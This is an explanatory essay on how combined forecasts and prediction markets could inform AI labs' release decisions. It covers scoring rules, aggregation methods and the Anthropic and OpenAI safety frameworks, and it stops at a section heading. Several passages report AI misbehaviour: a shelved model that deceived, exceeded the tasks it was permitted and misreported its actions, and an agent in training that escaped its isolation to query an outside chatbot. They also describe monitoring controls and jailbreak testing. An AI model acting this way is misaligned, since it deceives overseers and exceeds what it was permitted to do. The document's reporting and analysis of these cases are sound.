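# Combined forecasts and prediction markets in AI developers' release decisions

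## How forecasts are combined, and what a release decision involves

Before each launch, companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have to decide who may use the new model and with what restrictions. They base these decisions partly on tests and partly on judgements about the future, such as whether criminals will find the model useful or whether its filters will withstand attacks. These judgements are forecasts, even when nobody attaches a number to them.

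An organiser can produce a combined forecast by asking each member of a group for a probability and computing a single figure from the answers. In a prediction market, people instead trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Whether either method would improve release decisions depends a good deal on which decision the forecast is for and how the opinions are combined.

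### The options before a launch

The simplest option is full release, in which anyone can use the model subject only to the developer's ordinary terms and filters. Developers have recently chosen narrower options for their strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Release with safeguards and access for selected users are therefore separate options that a developer can use together.

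A developer can also change its decision as its safeguards improve. In April Anthropic gave its first Mythos-level model only to a limited group. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought at the time that no existing safeguards were sufficient, but it released a public version less than three months later. It later suspended and then restored access to both of its June models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic split its release again in September, offering Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

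A developer can also restrict a model to its own staff, but this still carries risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on a hard problem for a long time. Staff encountered new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. The model's persistence had also made it valuable. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that its mathematical work had led to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and that OpenAI later restored limited access for staff.

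Last, a developer can decide not to release a model. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company sets an especially high bar for models that reach users.

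These options come up at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A forecast could inform any of these reviews, but each review would need a different forecasting question.

### What each option turns on

Capability is the natural starting point for a release decision, because a developer can fully release a model that can do nothing dangerous, with little else to consider. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds for dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

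Tests can establish much of this, but estimating actual harm from a test score takes judgement. Anthropic had its models predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than AI systems built specifically for protein work. Viruses of this type deliver gene therapies, and the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. The test score can't establish how likely anyone is to try this, or to succeed.

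The decision to release a model with safeguards depends on whether the safeguards will hold against people with a strong motive to break them. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long an outsider would take to find a jailbreak and how much damage that person could do before the company notices. If the model is released only to selected users, the uncertainty is instead about who they are, how well they guard their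 access, and how much good they do with it.

What competitors will do matters for every option. Anthropic worries about "uplift", meaning help that a malicious actor could not have got elsewhere, so the amount of uplift depends on what else is available. If a competitor will release an equally capable model with weaker filters next month, holding back Anthropic's model prevents less harm, and defenders can't use that model in the meantime.

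Developers can sometimes use experiments to forecast the model's own behaviour, which decided the Astra case. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays past conversations with a candidate model and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in the company's study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method works because past conversations resemble future ones, so it is a poor guide to a rare attack by a determined stranger or to a competitor's launch date.

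Developers rely partly on human judgment to assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with internal and external experts among its sources for risk assessment, along with model evaluations, market analyses and monitoring after release. One way to run that consultation would be to ask each expert for a probability and combine the answers into a single forecast.

### Probabilities and how to score them

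A forecast consists of a question with clear criteria for settling it, a numerical estimate, and a check against the outcome, as Dardaman and Gupta (2023) explain in *Asking Better Questions*. "Will people misuse the model?" lacks such criteria. A usable question would be "Within six months of release, will a government agency publicly attribute to this model a cyberattack that caused more than $100 million in damage?", though it leaves out any misuse that no agency detects.

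A single forecast can rarely be judged right or wrong. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may have had bad judgement or bad luck. Over many forecasts, one can check whether a person is calibrated, for example whether about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance happened. The Brier score measures error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so a lower score is better.

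Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of ten possible incidents, and one occurs. Each of the nine that don't occur adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to the total, and the one that does adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The total is 0.90, so the Brier score, which is the average across the ten forecasts, is 0.09. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and one who said 2% every time would score about 0.096.

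That last figure is close to 0.09, even though the two people disagreed fivefold about the danger. The Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. When an event happens, someone who gave it 1% loses 0.98 and someone who gave it 0.01% loses 0.9998, which is almost the same. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) sets out the main alternative, the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On that scale the person who said 0.01% loses twice as much as the person who said 1%, which is a useful distinction when the harms being forecast are rare and severe.

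Under either rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting their honest belief. Some plausible rules lack this property. Neyman gives the example of a meteorologist paid in proportion to the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. If she thinks rain is 60% likely, she maximizes her expected pay by announcing 100%.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If one launch in twenty leads to a serious incident, a person who says 5% before every launch is perfectly calibrated, even though they give the same forecast for every model.

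### Polls, markets and conditional questions

In a forecasting poll, each participant states a probability, and the organiser uses a formula to combine the answers. Dardaman and Gupta name Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as public platforms of this kind; participants there earn a reputation from their scores. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet money, and the market price serves as the combined forecast.

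Suppose a contract that pays $1 if serious misuse occurs within six months of release, and nothing otherwise, sells for 8 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 15% will buy, expecting to get back 15 cents on average, while one who puts it at 3% will sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until nobody wants to risk more money at the current price. Traders with private information therefore have a reason to act on it, which moves the price. The more they stake, the further it moves, so a market gives more weight to people with more money or more confidence, whereas a poll weights everyone equally unless the organiser decides otherwise.

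In a market of a few dozen employees, participants may have no one to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which Neyman describes, avoids this problem. Participants change a posted probability one after another, and each receives their own score minus the score of the person before them. Under the Brier score, someone who moves the probability from 10% to 20% gains 0.17 if the event happens (0.81 − 0.64) and loses 0.03 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 20% therefore expects a small profit from the move, while someone who believes it is 10% expects a loss and leaves it unchanged.

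A poll or market is not much use for a decision if its question leaves out the decision. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a 20% chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given course of action would change it. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the probability of an event supposing that something else happens. A safety review needs to know how much the risk differs between release options, so forecasters might estimate a 12% chance of serious misuse if the developer releases the model fully, 4% if it releases the model with safeguards, and 3% if it gives access only to selected users.

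Conditional forecasts can be checked only for the option the developer takes, because nobody learns what would have happened under the others. A poll can therefore score only the forecasts whose condition came true, and a market returns the stakes on the rest. If the developer lets the market's prices pick the option, the market becomes a decision market, which has further theoretical problems.

### From five forecasts to one number

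Imagine that five people estimate the chance of serious misuse if the developer releases a model, and answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The developer has decided in advance not to go ahead if the chance exceeds 10%. (That limit is not a forecast. As Sarma and colleagues note, people who accept identical forecasts can still choose differently, because they tolerate different risks.)

The mean of the five answers is 12.4%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%.

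Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where an event's odds are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it will not. Here the odds are 1 to 49, 1 to 19 twice, 1 to 9, and 2 to 3. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is roughly 1 to 12, or a probability of about 7.8%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log odds, is equivalent.

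Some forecasters then "extremise" the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, to make it more confident. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5, for example, lowers 7.8% to about 2.4%.

The same five opinions yield 12.4%, 5%, 7.8% or 2.4%, depending on the formula used to combine them. Only the mean, 12.4%, is over the limit, so in this case the choice of formula determines the release decision.

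### Why anyone would extremise

There is a sound argument for extremising, even though it can look like manufacturing confidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine drawing a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two people each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly concludes that the chance it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If both watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right combined answer. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, which is four times as likely with the two-headed coin, so the right answer is 4/5. Every kind of average gives 2/3 in both cases, which is too low when they watched different flips.

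Averaging treats two pieces of evidence as if they were one. Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so the more the forecasters' evidence differs, the further one should move the average away from 50%. Neyman gives the limits: leaving the average log odds unchanged if everyone has seen the same evidence, and multiplying them by the number of forecasters if their evidence is wholly independent. The right multiplier between these limits is a guess, although multiplying by two did well on real forecasts in one study he cites. The staff of an AI company mostly read the same test results, which supports a small adjustment or none. A panel that mixed staff with outsiders such as bank security officers and virologists would justify a larger one.

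The direction of the adjustment matters even more than its size. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that the adjustment should move the average forecast away from the base rate, the frequency one would assume before hearing any forecasts. This means moving it away from 50% only when the base rate is 50%. In their example, it rains on 20% of days in a region. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have evidence for rain, and the adjustment should raise the figure.

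Applying this to the five forecasts reverses the result. Suppose serious misuse has followed 2% of comparable launches. Then 7.8% already reflects evidence of unusual danger, and a push of the same strength away from 2% gives about 14.6%, well over the limit. If the five people's evidence were wholly independent, the correct figure would be 96%. That figure isn't credible, because five people who assess one model share most of what they know. But it shows that the result depends heavily on how much evidence they are assumed to share, which can't be determined from the five percentages alone. A new kind of model also has no obvious base rate, so somebody has to choose one.

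### The lone warning

The person who said 40% may be careless, or may have spent the week attacking the safeguards and found a way through. The figures below show the combined forecast each formula gives as the fifth forecast rises and the other four stay the same.

| Method | Fifth person says 40% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.4% | 20.4% | 24.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.8% | 10.7% | 18.6% |
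| The same, pushed away from 50% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| The same, pushed away from a 2% base rate | 14.6% | 22.6% | 43.3% |

The one forecaster's warning has no effect on the median. It has almost no effect under the usual form of extremising, which still gives a combined forecast of under 10% when one of the five forecasters is practically certain of serious misuse.

For this reason among others, the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain mean. If one of several experts has the right picture and nobody can tell which, averaging their probabilities is correct. When the stakes are high, the possibility that the worried expert has good reasons also deserves more attention than exactly how calm another expert is. Averaging log odds reverses that emphasis, so one overconfident optimist can nearly override the others. If the most relaxed of the five had said 0.001% instead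 of 2%, the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 7.8% to 1.8%, while the plain mean would barely move, from 12.4% to 12.0%.

An argument for the geometric method is that a very low probability sometimes comes from the only person who has checked. Neyman gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed and finds nothing, another checks the second and also finds nothing, and each splits nearly all the probability between the two beds they have not checked. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The mean of their forecasts gives that bed a probability of about 50%, while the geometric method gives it about 95%.

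Readers of *Average probabilities* used two examples to argue about averaging forecasts. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which is absurdly high. In the second, ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus behind Covid-19, and says one in ten. The forecasts are the same as in the lottery example, but here the tenth person is right.

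No formula can separate those two cases, because it uses only the percentages and the difference lies in the reasons behind them. The organiser of a poll can see the 40%, ask the person who gave it what they know, and let the other four revise their answers before combining them. In a market, that person can push the price up by buying, but only as far as their money allows, and nobody else can tell from a price of 8 cents whether five people broadly agree or one of them is alarmed.

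## What developers' own documents say about how release decisions are made

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule for averaging its experts' probability estimates. Under each company's safety framework, specialists write reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and one or two executives read them and decide whether to release the model. The reports include a good deal of forecasting, mostly in words rather than numbers.

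### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, independently of model launches. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose markedly greater risks than before. A launch requires a new public analysis only if Anthropic judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

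Anthropic lists four abilities that call for stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with a basic technical education make known types, and replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones. The third is the ability of a widely trusted AI system to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is the ability to automate or dramatically speed up research in fields that include AI. For each ability, Anthropic's specialists set out the test results and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

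Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive the report and the criticism and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. They need explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose most of the risk.

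Anthropic publishes the report without the sensitive parts and has to disclose each cut. At least 200 employees see the full text. Independent review is required if the trust asks for it. It is also required if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the cuts prevent readers of the public version from judging the conclusions. The reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion can arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

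### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's separate framework for meeting legal duties in California and the EU uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A forecasting question could use either definition as its resolution criterion, although it might be hard to establish that a particular model had contributed to the harm.

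OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. It can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so high scores alone don't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how someone could still cause severe harm and how well each protection works.

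Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Like a forecasting panel, the group is meant to bring together a range of perspectives, but the framework has no procedure for combining its members' views. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. The group's recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who also appoints the chair and members and can accept the recommendation, reject it, or decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it, a power that Anthropic's policy does not spell out for its own board.

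OpenAI has added to this procedure since 2025. In November 2026 it described new "safety cases", which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. The Safety Advisory Group may also examine the reviews a model goes through between research, internal use and release, but OpenAI does not promise that the group will examine every one.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes what each review involves. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and watching what it does. When staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. Staff also replay records of past coding work to see how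 the model tends to act. Public release requires more tests, including outside tests for the most capable models, and a further review of the alerts that monitors raised during internal use.

These stages produce figures that a forecaster could use to estimate, for example, the chance that OpenAI would catch a dangerous escape in time. On September 20, an agent in training got through a gap in its isolation and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds.

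Outsiders mostly see the system card, which contains the test results and the reasons for the decision, except what OpenAI removes for safety or commercial reasons. Since November, four research organisations have also had staff embedded in the company. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

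In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms would make it hard for an outsider to find out how many staff had misgivings about a launch.

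| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A Risk Report every 3–6 months; an extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model | Any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold; a review before each change of stage |
| What counts as evidence | Tests of ability and behaviour, safeguards, threat analysis, benefits | Automated tests, expert follow-up, tests of safeguards, safety cases |
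| Who recommends | Internal specialists, with comments from colleagues | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if the case leans on competitors' risks; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards | The board can reverse a decision |
| What outsiders see | Redacted Risk Report, system card, independent review in some cases | System card, outside tests in some cases, reports by embedded assessors |

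### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers' policies share much of this structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent testing organisation METR, lists several shared features. The policies include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. They also set out when to test models and provide for some internal and external oversight.

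Developers' frameworks, as they stood in 2025, differed mainly in what triggered a response. Google DeepMind ran "early warning" tests with an alert level, which was meant to forecast that a model might reach a dangerous ability before the next round of testing. Meta would withhold a model it rated high-risk and stop developing one it rated critical. The ratings depended on how much the model itself contributed to a catastrophic scenario, and therefore partly on what other tools could do. Microsoft screened models with a quick set of indicators, examined the strongest ones in depth and left the decision to executive officers. xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests in testing. That figure is a frequency on a fixed set of questions, and somebody still has to judge what it implies about harm outside the laboratory.

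### Margins for later improvement

A model can become more dangerous after testing if people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to better tools, or if its developer trains it further. Developers therefore need a safety margin in their tests, and to choose it they have to predict how much the model's abilities will grow.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set this margin at a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The buffer was meant to keep the company from reaching a dangerous level of capability without noticing. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the requirement and instead asked its staff for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect test results. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer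 should be.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it missed its own standard in one area of risk. It had not designed its tests around the sixfold buffer and relied instead on observation and rough, unscored predictions. Anthropic thought the danger minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in future.

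OpenAI treats a test result as the least a model can do, and has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This rule is cautious, but its strictness depends on how low a probability must be before a reviewer can rule something out, which is not stated. One reviewer might be unwilling to do so at 2%, while another might be willing at up to 20%.

### Expecting to cross a threshold

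Some rules can apply before a model has demonstrated a capability. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can take effect if the company's staff "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without major help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

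Doubling the rate of progress more than doubles the gain in a year, because progress multiplies from year to year. Suppose developers normally triple their computing power in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so developers progressing at double the rate would achieve that in one year.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady progress would not count if AI assistance was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, since the trend might well continue without accelerating. Anyone writing a forecasting question about automated research would face the same choices, and two forecasters who agreed about the future could report very different probabilities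 if they read the question differently. The word "expect" has already mattered, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

OpenAI's framework has several triggers of this kind. The company starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company picks a point before release to test the model. It treats models that have reached the Critical level, or are "forecasted to reach" it, with extreme caution.

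In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a forecast that Astra, then in development, might reach the Critical level in hacking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company held up a significant amount of research related to the model until the work could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that on September 1, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The forecast was right, but "might" is compatible with almost any probability, so the result does not show how good the company's forecasters are.

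### What competitors will do

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. Version 3 ended this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It said this had not happened yet but looked "likely enough" to prepare for. Anthropic therefore rewrote its central commitment partly because of a judgement about how competitors would behave, which is also a forecast.

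The current version includes commitments that depend on competitors' models and safeguards. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their precautions and will delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay a launch.

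The standard of proof matters a great deal here. Suppose Anthropic's experts think there is a 40% chance that a rival will have a comparable model within six months. That is hardly clear evidence that nobody will, so the commitment to delay would probably not apply, even though the experts think it more likely than not that Anthropic is safely ahead. With a 5% chance, it probably would. The policy does not specify where between those figures the commitment begins, or how soon "soon" is. (Anthropic stresses that it can pause in other circumstances too.)

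OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has already released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must also conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. A competitor's release is easy enough to confirm, but judging the effect on overall risk requires a conditional forecast of the harm to expect with and without the looser safeguards.

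### Numbers, individual estimates and later checks

Neither company's framework requires a numerical probability of harm, a record of what each expert believed, or a later check of how accurate those beliefs were, but some of the rules come close to requiring these.

OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model. It expresses the results as tiers of model capability. It also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Each condition could become a forecasting question. For example, if a safety case would fail once somebody published a reliable way around the filters, reviewers could estimate the probability of that happening within three months, and someone could later check whether it did.

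Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims about misalignment in words. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says two of the supporting arguments show only that it is "somewhat unlikely". These phrases convey how much weight the company puts on each argument, but a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% will think the danger is smaller than one who takes it to mean 30%.

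The policy requires Anthropic to review, in each report, any decisions to use a risky model internally that it has made since the previous report, and to discuss whether they still seem reasonable. The board and the trust also receive the internal criticism of a draft, which preserves some dissent. Neither practice shows whether the staff who worried most, or least, tend to be right.

The closest thing to a scored forecast concerns Anthropic's own work. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on October 6. The forecast had a clear question, a deadline and a published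 outcome, but no percentage, so its score depends on what "moderate confidence" meant. A 70% forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.09, and a 50% forecast would earn 0.25, which is no better than chance.

### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI cited tests of behaviour when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting with difficult tasks, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models.

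Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes further details from the *Wall Street Journal* in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train later models from the same base.

Comparison with an existing product makes such decisions easier. OpenAI could see that the candidate was less honest than the model it would replace without knowing the probability of a disaster. Comparison is less helpful when a model is better than its predecessor in some ways and worse in others, as this one was, because someone then has to weigh a gain in usefulness against more unauthorised actions. Jain's statement gave no numerical value for the bar. Because OpenAI never released the model, nobody can check how it would have behaved with users.

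Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April because it lacked sufficient safeguards, and the main concern was hacking. The model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. This head start helps only if attackers do not soon get a comparable model, so the plan relied on an estimate of how fast others would catch up as well as on the test results.

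The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, since none of its four thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic had revised the policy on April 2 to clarify that it could hold a model back even when its written commitments did not require it to. The behaviour at issue in the Astra case was also not one of the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks under its framework, although the company can count a lack of deception as evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. Forecasts limited to the official thresholds could therefore have missed what decided both launches.

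### Why the developers prefer tests and written arguments

In their documents, the companies object to fixing tests and safeguards in advance, but they do not argue directly against probabilities. Anthropic found that tests chosen beforehand may miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. It also came to think that lists of required safeguards were too rigid, and it now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, which leaves room for new evidence. OpenAI formally tracks only dangers for which it can build or adopt a meaningful test.

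There is a good case for using both tests and written arguments, because another team can repeat a test and a critic can find the weak step in an argument. A forecast of 8% given without reasons can't be checked in either way. As in the lottery and virus examples, a panel can arrive at the same percentages for good reasons or bad ones.

Anthropic's chief executive raises a more philosophical objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. This is a sound reason to distrust a single figure for the danger of AI, but a much weaker objection to conditional forecasts, which estimate how the risk changes with developers' choices.

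Critics reply that the company itself decides what counts as a strong argument. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the whole arrangement depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time. Anthropic conceded part of the critics' point in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automated research but acknowledged that this determination required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) urges developers to borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and to do much of the risk management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

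Subjective judgement is probably unavoidable with a new kind of model, even if experts write down percentages, but percentages can be scored against what happens. If a company calls serious misuse "unlikely" before each of ten launches and it follows two of them, the company can claim that it was right every time. If it had given a 3% chance each time, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its next estimate.

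Catastrophes are probably too rare to score forecasters on, but the release documents contain many smaller predictions that can be checked within months, such as whether the next model will cross a threshold, whether a rival will catch up, and how long a set of filters will remain effective. OpenAI settled within weeks whether Astra would reach the Critical level. If each member of its Safety Advisory Group had written down a probability in August, the company would have had a first data point by September on whose judgement to weigh more heavily next time.

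## Cases in which forecasts or pooled staff judgements entered a release decision

Three years before the Astra decision, OpenAI asked forecasters about the launch of GPT-4. It released the model in March 2023 and described the exercise in a few sentences of the system card. Anthropic has since relied much more on pooled opinion. In February 2026, its main evidence that a new model had not crossed a capability threshold was the answers of 16 employees.

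### The GPT-4 forecasters

OpenAI worried that an impressive launch could make rival developers hurry, and that they might then neglect safety. In the GPT-4 system card, it called this "acceleration risk", a term that covered falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the earlier arrival of more powerful AI.

OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how changing the timing and publicity of GPT-4's launch, or the way the company sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. OpenAI defined expertise by scores in forecasting competitions, so forecasters did not need a background in AI. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

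OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements to the model, partly because of acceleration risk. It partly addressed the question of publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement achieves little when a model offers something new that anyone can use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which spread very fast after a low-key launch the previous November. It did not explain why it decided against the longer delay.

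The system card also gives readers little basis for judging the forecasts, because OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the indicators, the probabilities or the size of the predicted effects. "Would reduce acceleration" could mean that a delay cuts the chance of a rushed rival launch by one percentage point or by thirty, and only the larger cut would be much of a reason to hold back a product for half a year.

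OpenAI could have believed every forecast, even one of a large effect, and still launched in March. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from what users do, and the forecasters addressed only one part of the risk.

So the launch date does not show that OpenAI ignored its forecasters. It is unclear when they gave their answers. If they did so in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI could have spent some of its six months of preparation responding to them. Measuring their influence would require the launch plans from before and after the forecasts. If the plans were the same, it would also help to know whether any forecast could have changed OpenAI's decision.

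No one can check whether the forecasters were right about the delay, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 only once. The company called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

In the same passage, OpenAI quoted a commitment from its charter that does include a probability. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that trigger would require a forecast, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

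### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

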